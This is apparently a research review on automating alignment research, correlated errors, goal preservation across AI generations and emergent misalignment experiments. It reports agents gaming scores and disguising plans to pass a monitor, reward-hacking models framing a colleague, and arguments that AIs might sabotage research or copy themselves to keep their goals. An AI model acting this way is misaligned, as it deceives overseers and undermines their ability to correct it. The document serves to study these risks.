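Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new agent isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is unsafe. A study always clears a safe model, but also clears an unsafe one 20% of the time. If one study clears the model, the chance that it is unsafe falls to

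0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

If ten independent studies clear it, the chance falls to about one in ten million.

Now suppose that all the studies assume the model can't tell when researchers are testing it. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and then every study would clear an unsafe model. If the assumption is true, each study independently clears an unsafe model about 11% of the time. A single study is as reliable as before, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.2. But the chance that *n* studies all clear an unsafe model is now

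c + (1 − c)qⁿ

where *c* is the chance that the shared assumption is false and *q* is each study's error rate when it is true. However many studies there are, this never falls below *c*.

| Studies that clear the model | Chance it is unsafe if errors are independent | Chance it is unsafe if the studies share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% |

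The ten related studies provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred related studies would provide no more. Adding a single study that didn't rely on the shared assumption would help much more. If that study also found the model safe, the risk would fall from 9.1% to 2%. In practice, researchers may not know which assumptions their studies share.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than 33% of the time.

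Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, and that more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a checker from another company may therefore be less independent of the model it checks. When one model was used to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted mistakes that it also made.

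*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Averaging *n* equally accurate forecasts whose errors have correlation *r* helps as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With these correlations, ten forecasts would be worth only 1.2 to 1.3 independent ones. But part of the correlation comes from surprising events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and not from shared bias.

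### Weak teachers and strong students

Those two studies tested models on questions and forecasts rather than research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a real problem from alignment research, which was how people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the people. It labels training data, with many mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The score is

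performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the student achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the score is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The agents were free to invent methods and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the two scores aren't a direct comparison of research ability.

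When Wen and colleagues let the copies choose their own directions, the copies soon concentrated on a few approaches and made less progress. Giving each copy a different, vague starting point prevented this.

The agents' methods worked less well on data other than the data they were developed on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code.

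The researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested this way. The researchers suspect they didn't get enough information out of the larger model, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

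The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries. But some shortcuts also worked on the harder questions meant to test whether a method generalized, so success on new data didn't prove that a method was sound.

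### Ten known alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied agents to ten problems that already have public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

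The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before each run. For every benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where 1 is a perfect score and the baseline is the score before the agent's training. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 40% instead of the ordinary average of 57%, and one that made no progress on any one of them would get zero.

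Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for specification gaming). For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in almost all audits, in which another model invented new scenarios to provoke bad behavior.

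Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat theirs on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it benefited from luck.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. No cheating attempt became a reported result. However, Claude models did both the research and the monitoring, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating the monitors failed to recognize.

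The appendices to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the study, show how much the results depended on the choice of tests. When one team optimized for a single benchmark of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second.

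Refusing more requests was also an easy way to look safer. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. Without that check, the scores would have favored a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Higher benchmark scores didn't always mean safer behavior either. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the deception ranking, using a ten-point scale where lower is safer. The top-ranked method scored 5.7, and one from the middle scored 5.4. Both were safer than the untrained model, which scored 7.5.

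The winning methods may also have made the models less useful. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the problems. The capability check missed these drops because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a final experiment, closer to how a company might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score, the audit covered only the ten known problems, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

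### From measurable problems to unmeasurable ones

Chen and colleagues chose problems where benchmarks measure whether a fix works, partly because the argument about undetected errors applies less there. They warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The experiments therefore don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that they do.

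When agents in the experiments had to improve several different benchmarks at once, the gains usually appeared in new scenarios too. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that better scores on imperfect tests can't be used to predict behavior elsewhere at all. But people had to choose those benchmarks and foresee that agents might exploit refusals, and they couldn't determine from the scores whether they had missed another shortcut. Even work on a measurable alignment problem therefore depends on some of the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

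The agents' similar ideas also support the concern about correlated errors. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique. For jailbreaks, starting five agents from five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the added variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Agents may converge on a technique because it is good, but their agreement would look equally convincing if they had converged on a bad assumption.

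Wen and colleagues suggest that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project, despite flawed human feedback. Checking whether this worked would be difficult, because calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct labels, which fuzzy tasks don't have. The uneven transfer to code and the failure in production are reasons not to assume that a method will keep working where nobody can measure it.

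Another approach is to split a hard judgment into parts that people can check, or to have two AIs debate it. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some parts would still need difficult judgments. Existing methods also don't include a way to recombine the answers when their errors are related, which is the problem in the example of the ten studies.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about part of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have evaluated fairly well in the past. Agents might then run most of the experiments while people make the final safety assessment. This would reduce the risk, but agents would still make many small choices, such as which behaviors to test for, and people would have to combine the results of a rapidly growing number of studies.

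Some failures may also be too new or rare to have a benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimize. Others may appear only after days of work. With 30-minute training runs, a team of five agents could try about 150 methods in two days. If each test took two days and each agent ran one at a time, the team would finish only five in that time. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

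## Arguments about whether an AI can pass its goals to a successor

An AI that helps build its successor faces the same problem as an alignment researcher, whatever its own goals are. It has to produce a more capable system that pursues particular goals, then find out whether it succeeded. If agents make silent errors in this work, goals could change from one generation to the next without the agents or anyone else noticing.

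### Why an agent would want its successor to share its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would try to keep its goals. An agent chooses between plans by how well they serve its current goals. A successor with different goals would spend its whole future on something else, so building one is a bad plan by the agent's current goals. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that the robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

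In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this motive goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will readily change a subgoal when it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals. Bostrom considers the motive even more basic than survival, because software can copy itself, and a copy with the same goals can keep pursuing them.

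Both list exceptions. An agent might change its goals to make a promise or a threat believable, or drop part of them to save storage. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. Omohundro considered such goals too obscure to matter much, but an AI that wanted people to be able to correct it would have one.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

An AI that wants its successor to share its goals may not be able to build one that does. Omohundro described goals as a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a value, which an agent could copy into its successor. He accepted that the first systems' goals might be buried in a complicated algorithm, but expected the systems to work out what those goals were and state them clearly.

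Current models would have difficulty passing their goals to a successor. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model's behavior scores well, and any goals that result are spread across those weights, where nobody can reliably read them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib concludes that aligning a more capable AI would be about as hard for an AI as it is for people. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that AI systems act as if they had goals.

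Suppose training rewards an AI for making paper clips. The AI learns to bend metal into the right shape, and comes to value bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward formula. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher on the formula, but the first AI considers it a failure because it takes metal away from bending.

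Goal misgeneralization is when an AI learns a goal that merely coincided with reward during training, and it has happened in experiments. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded only for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, there were always more chests than keys. When researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half were useless.

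To pass on its real goals, then, an AI would first have to read them from its own weights. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs may eventually be able to do this, or to build a kind of AI that is easier to understand.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) argues that the first step may be easier, because an AI about as capable as people would need to align only a slightly more capable successor and could use the training recipe that had worked on itself. This is a good argument for an AI that has the goals its developers intended, but a weaker one for an AI whose goals arose by accident, because the recipe was designed to produce different goals. The same accidental goals might arise again, but the AI would have to change something about the training to get a more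 capable model, and that change might also affect the model's goals.

### When an AI might hold back

If an AI with good goals fails to pass them to its successor, people lose something valuable. If the AI's goals were bad, the successor's will be different but not necessarily better.

An AI with good goals can also ask its developers and other AIs to check the successor, while one with bad goals has to hide what it is checking for, and its successor still has to pass the developers' tests. But a bad goal might be much simpler than human values, and therefore easier to pass on.

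Salib argues that an AI that can't align its successor will probably choose not to build one. Whether it holds back depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: recognizing the risk from a more capable AI, building one, and aligning it. AIs that recognize the risk first stop until they can align what they build, while AIs that learn to align successors before they recognize the risk never have a reason to stop.

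He expects AIs to recognize the risk first, then learn to build more capable AIs, and solve alignment last. Recognizing the risk takes only the knowledge that one has goals and that a successor may not share them. Building a more capable AI also takes advanced research skill. Alignment seems harder still, because there appear to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is also aligned. People show the same pattern, since almost anyone can understand the risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

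But an AI that understands the risk might still accept it. Suppose a successor would pursue the AI's goals *G* times as effectively, keeps them with probability *q*, and is worth nothing to the AI if it doesn't. Let *s* be how well the AI expects its goals to fare if it holds back, where 1 means that it carries on undisturbed. Building the successor is the better choice when

qG > s

With *q* = 0.3 and *G* = 2, the left side is 0.6, so an AI that can carry on undisturbed should not build a successor. If it expects its developers to replace it soon, *s* might be only 0.2, and it should build one. Even without that threat, it should build one if *G* is 10. Salib's AI is patient and expects to solve alignment later, which can raise *s* well above 1, so his argument is strongest for an AI that is secure and patient.

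Competition between developers makes that security unlikely, and Salib acknowledges that people may keep improving AI whatever the AIs prefer. He suggests that AIs might then cooperate to stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and producing false results that lead researchers to dead ends. Such sabotage would look much like the ordinary errors that auditors already find in agents' work. There is no evidence that any of those errors were sabotage, but a high rate of accidental errors would make sabotage harder to recognize.

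Salib predicted that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs. So far progress has sped up, and agents help train other models when asked, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because people still direct the work and current models may have no lasting goals they would act to protect.

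How long an AI would hold back depends on how hard alignment is, and researchers disagree about that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. If alignment turns out to be easy, an AI with good goals could pass them on, but so could an AI with bad goals, which would have less reason to wait.

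### A model of ten generations

A simple model shows how errors add up over many successors. Suppose each attempt to train a successor keeps the goals with probability *q*. Checks catch a share *d* of the failures, and whoever is in charge then discards the model and tries again. The goals survive an attempt with probability *q* and change unnoticed with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). The remaining attempts are repeated, so the chance that a generation ends in an undetected change is

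u = (1 − q)(1 − d) / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

The chance that the goals survive *n* generations is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The table uses *q* = 0.8 only as an illustration, since nobody has measured *q*.

| Share of failures caught (*d*) | Undetected change per generation (*u*) | Goals intact after ten generations | Average attempts per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 31% | 1.11 |
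| 0.9 | 2.4% | 78% | 1.22 |

Good checks make a large difference and require about a fifth more training runs. But they would have to catch about 96% of failures to give a 90% chance of getting through ten generations.

The model assumes no false alarms, independent errors, and no later repair of a change. False alarms would mainly add attempts. If the checks in the last row also rejected 30% of the successors that had kept their goals, each generation would take 1.7 attempts on average, and the chance of the goals surviving ten generations would fall from 78% to 70%.

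Dependent errors can raise the chance that goals stay intact over many generations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the checks can't detect changed goals, perhaps because models recognize when someone is testing them. Suppose also that the checks otherwise work so well that the average chance of an undetected change in a generation is still 2.4%. The chance of ten intact generations then rises to 87%, because the failures are concentrated in the case where the checks don't work. In that case, however, the chance is only 11%, and a successor that passes its checks looks the same whether or not the checks work.

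The model also treats a change of goals as all or nothing, although goals could shift gradually. Suppose some tendency grows by 3% in every generation, and a check detects only changes of more than 10%. If the check compares each generation with the one before, it will never detect the change, even though the tendency is 34% stronger after ten generations. If it compares each generation with the first model, it will detect the change after four generations.

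### Whether the checks get worse

The model's most doubtful assumption may be that *q* and *d* stay constant. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, gives a reason to expect checks to weaken. When developers catch a misaligned AI, they correct or remove it, but the ones they miss remain. After many rounds, most of the remaining misalignment is of a kind the checks can't detect.

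Correcting an AI can also weaken the detector used to check it. In a small training simulation, each time the detector reported a problem, training reduced the problem but also made the detector a little less accurate. If *d* starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 each generation, the chance of ten intact generations is 28%, compared with 78% if *d* stays at 0.9.

Clymer and colleagues are not convinced by their own argument, which starts from the idea that alignment is a rare arrangement of a model's weights, so random changes will tend to destroy it. Misalignment that stays hidden from every test is also a rare arrangement. Models would drift from alignment to hidden misalignment only if there were far more ways to be secretly misaligned than aligned, if training could move a model from one to the other without hurting performance along the way, and if training tended to produce whichever kind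 of arrangement is more common. As far as Clymer and colleagues knew, nobody had tested these claims.

Selection can also slow drift. In one simulation of 10,000 agents, each agent had its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Agents that changed quickly were often caught and replaced, so the remaining ones were increasingly stable. Alignment declined with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. When the simulation started with few stable agents, though, much more hidden misalignment built up before the drift slowed.

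They conclude that the drift hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was not trained to be harmless or honest, but its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. They think the hypothesis might fit more powerful systems better.

A stronger AI might also make fewer errors. If the chance of losing the goals starts at 20% and halves with every generation, the goals have a 65% chance of surviving ten generations without any checks. That chance stays close to 65% over any number of further generations, because nearly all of the risk comes from the first few. In that case, the earliest successors are the most important to check, and they are also the ones people can understand best.

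But a stronger AI also has to align a stronger successor, so its failure rate might not fall. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that, in alignment research, training on human feedback may remove mainly the errors that people notice.

### An AI that wants to be corrected

The model's assumption that nobody repairs a change is too pessimistic if AIs help with repairs. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents would want successors that share their own goals, but a corrigible agent would want successors that share its overseer's goals, even if it slightly misunderstood those goals. Even without knowing exactly what the overseer wants, it can know that the overseer would like such errors fixed.

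Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side leads back to the middle, rather than along a balance beam, where it would lead to a fall. If an AI is willing to be corrected, the motive to preserve its goals that Omohundro described helps people, because it also preserves that willingness.

Suppose the model also gives each generation a 30% chance of restoring goals that an earlier one lost. With *q* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, the chance that the goals are intact after ten generations is then 73%, compared with 31% without repair. Over further generations, the chance stays at 73% with repair but keeps falling toward zero without it. In general, with a repair rate *r*, the chance settles at *r*/(*r* + *u*).

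This works only while the AI remains corrigible. Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to a mind could destroy this property, and that training may fail to make the AI reliably corrigible in unfamiliar situations. He also distinguishes an AI that accepts correction because the overseer wants it to from one that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values. In the second case, a slight difference in values could make the AI and its overseer opponents. He calls the argument informal.

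*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) objects that people and AIs can repair only the faults they can find. The paper compares this to testing a new kind of ship on a lake. The shipbuilder can fix every leak that appears there and still not know whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, early tests can't reproduce what happens to an AI as it runs ten large research projects, redesigns parts of itself and thinks hard about what it wants. The AI can only guess how this would change it. Training away each bad behavior may also hide its cause.

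In the model, this would mean a repair rate near zero for the changes that matter most. Gillen agrees that fixing visible faults helps, but he expects the benefit to run out quickly and thinks the approach will almost certainly fail. He reached that conclusion by imagining flaws that could pass every available test, and he admits that looking for such flaws could lead him to overestimate the risk. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the repair rate is fixed, but it doesn't show that the rate is close to zero.

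### Copying instead of training

An AI could avoid much of the problem by copying itself instead of training a successor. An exact copy of its weights would have the same learned goals, so *q* would be 1 or close to it. Many copies, or copies on faster chips, could achieve much more than the original alone. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) notes that in controlled tests, models with downloadable weights have copied themselves to another server and started running there.

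Salib replies that a goal may refer to the AI itself. If an AI wants to maximize the metal that *it* bends, a copy with the same goal is a competitor. He adds that large groups often act against the aims of their members, and that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities. These replies are weaker than his case against training a successor. An AI that cares about the state of the world, rather than its own part in it, would have an ally in each copy. Salib himself also calls faster hardware a relatively low-risk improvement.

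Copying an AI with poor research judgment, even a thousand times, would not improve that judgment. Copies can also diverge without any change to their weights. Clymer and colleagues expect agents with long-term memory to sometimes change their values as they work.

The AI could continue training its own weights instead of building a successor. Salib answers that this carries the same risk, because the modified AI might have new goals and would then want to keep those.

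But the risk depends on what the AI changes. In a 2023 research agenda, Quintin Pope and two collaborators argue that a model's behavior comes mostly from its training data. Most improvements to training algorithms have so far been "value neutral", meaning they don't favor one set of values over another. If this continues, an AI could give its successor a better optimizer and the same data without much risk to its goals.

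Changing the data is riskier. Suppose an AI with a slight prejudice against some group removes implausible texts from its successor's training data. It will tend to keep texts hostile to the group and remove favorable ones. The successor will then be more prejudiced and will filter the next set of data more heavily. The prejudice would grow even if each AI followed its instructions as well as it could.

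### Errors that change goals

Many research errors would make a successor less capable without affecting its goals. Suppose an agent writes a new optimizer for its successor, but the code never applies the correction term. The successor may learn more slowly and score lower than planned, but its data and rewards are unchanged, so its goals are probably much the same as they would have been without the bug. Someone may also notice the low score and find the bug.

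Now suppose the agent makes a mistake in the program that grades the successor's practice tasks, so that the program gives credit when the successor reports that it has tested its code, whether or not it has. The successor may still learn to write good code and do well on benchmarks, but training also rewards false reports. In the model, only the second mistake lowers *q*, and a benchmark of coding ability would do little to raise *d*.

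Lermen argues that this difference holds generally, because capabilities are easier to score and harder to fake than alignment. An agent could therefore become much more reliable at raising scores without becoming equally reliable at preserving goals.

This also means that an agent's overall error rate, as measured by audits and benchmarks, can't be used to estimate 1 − *q*. Most of those errors wouldn't change a successor's goals. But a single mistake in the data or rewards could change them broadly if it causes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

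## Experiments on how training mistakes change a model's values

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. In every example, an assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, where it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

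*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison datasets that help explain why. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on either dataset seemed normal in the original tests, so Betley and colleagues suspected that the insecure code mattered less than what it suggested about the assistant's intentions. If so, a mistake in the data does more harm when the data offers no innocent explanation for it.

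Other narrow flaws have similar effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that models became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about topics such as car maintenance, but not after training on good advice. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice had the same result. The researchers built that grader on purpose, but an agent could build one by accidentally reversing a sign in the scoring program.

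Even good data may cause some misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers people had posted on a public website. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment than the highest-voted ones, but both caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from further training weakening a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

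### How much the effect varies

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen flawed datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, and calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

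For example, if a model was deceptive in 60% of its answers before training and 77% afterward, the shift would be 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Training on good answers to the same questions caused almost no shift, so the flawed answers caused most of the effect. The highest and lowest figures are both uncertain. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been incompetent rather than misaligned. The training method may have changed too little of Qwen3.8-27B to affect its behavior. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset.

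The usual test for emergent misalignment, the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, missed some of these changes. A developer who used only this test would have concluded that the insecure code and the bad answers to mathematics problems were both harmless training data. Averaged over the eight models, training on either dataset produced almost no misaligned answers to the test questions, but the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the bad mathematics answers shifted deception by 0.31.

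### Learning to exploit faulty tasks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model can also become misaligned through trial and error. They gave a model coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could pass by cheating, and described the cheats in its instructions or in documents it trained on. The model learned specification gaming, which these studies call reward hacking. In other tests, it pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

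Anthropic didn't release the model or the tasks, so researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with four open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that the models learned to cheat fairly reliably but did not consistently become misaligned. When the instructions described the cheats, the most misaligned models misbehaved in about 4–6% of cases, averaged over several tests. When the models learned about the cheats from documents instead, two of the four learned to use them, and those two misbehaved in 6–13% of cases on average. Most of this misbehavior came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. One model framed the colleague 65% of the time.

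The researchers got their most extreme examples by accident, when a configuration error gave the cheating instructions to models that had already trained on the documents. One of these models framed the colleague 71% of the time, although another became less misaligned than before. An ordinary research error had changed how the models behaved, but in an experiment already designed to produce misaligned models.

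Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their misalignment scores had risen. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. This is good evidence that learning to cheat caused the rise, rather than the additional training.

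The most obvious remedy is to remove the loopholes from the training tasks, and doing so kept misalignment low. Another is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions describe the bad behavior as acceptable. Like the dataset in which users asked for insecure code, this gives the model an innocent explanation for the behavior. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way still cheated but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from inoculation prompting, so the benefit may depend on the model or the tasks.

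Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this explanation in advance, with about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults. When they questioned the model afterward, it approved of cheating and defended that view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents, with training runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. An agent that only interviewed its successor about its beliefs could therefore badly misjudge how further training would change the successor.

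### Misalignment that standard tests miss

An accidental flaw would usually affect only a small part of a model's training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether good data would cancel it out by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the coding data, the rate was 25%. It was still 22% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

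The cue can be much more ordinary than a coding format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A test can miss this kind of misalignment. Suppose a model misbehaves on 22% of prompts in a certain format and never on others. If one test prompt in a hundred has that format, a test with 500 answers will contain about one bad answer on average, and a third of such tests will contain none. In the model of ten generations, adding tests would catch few of these failures unless someone guessed the cue that triggers them.

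Training on good data after the bad data worked better than mixing the two, but it helps only if someone knows that the model needs it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 good examples fully suppressed the effect of training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good examples and still found misaligned answers in the coding format, but only 0.4% of the time.

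Inoculation prompting can also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. When Dubiński and colleagues used it while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the model seemed aligned until they repeated the training instruction. It then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 22% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The 12% figure is probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

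### Traits passed through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible flaw. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loves cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student named cats as its favorite animal more often than before. The teacher and student generally had to share the same base model, the version before fine-tuning.

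An agent that writes training data for a new version of itself could meet this condition. Its successor might then inherit traits that nobody chose to pass on, and reading the data wouldn't reveal them. A successor with a new base model would probably not inherit traits this way.

The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. This rose to 50% with a medium-sized addition but only 22% with a much larger one, and the effect disappeared when all of the model's weights were trained. The 50% also fell to 13% when the conversation didn't start with the instructions used in training.

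These results make subliminal learning a less likely cause of changed goals in large training runs that update all of a model's weights. But Nief and colleagues tested preferences for things such as animals, trees and bands, mostly in two small models, so the results don't show whether a large model could pass on its attitude to human oversight this way.

### Whether intended values carry over

Preserving goals also requires that the values a developer tries to teach carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on different kinds of examples.

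| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, so they were the least like the test. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. Training on test-like cases can also teach a model to pass the test without improving elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus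 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases.

A mistake in producing the advice data could also easily go unnoticed. Claude wrote a first version of each answer, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than before training. An agent that skipped this step would still have thousands of sensible-looking answers, and might discover the problem only after training a model on them and testing it on something different.

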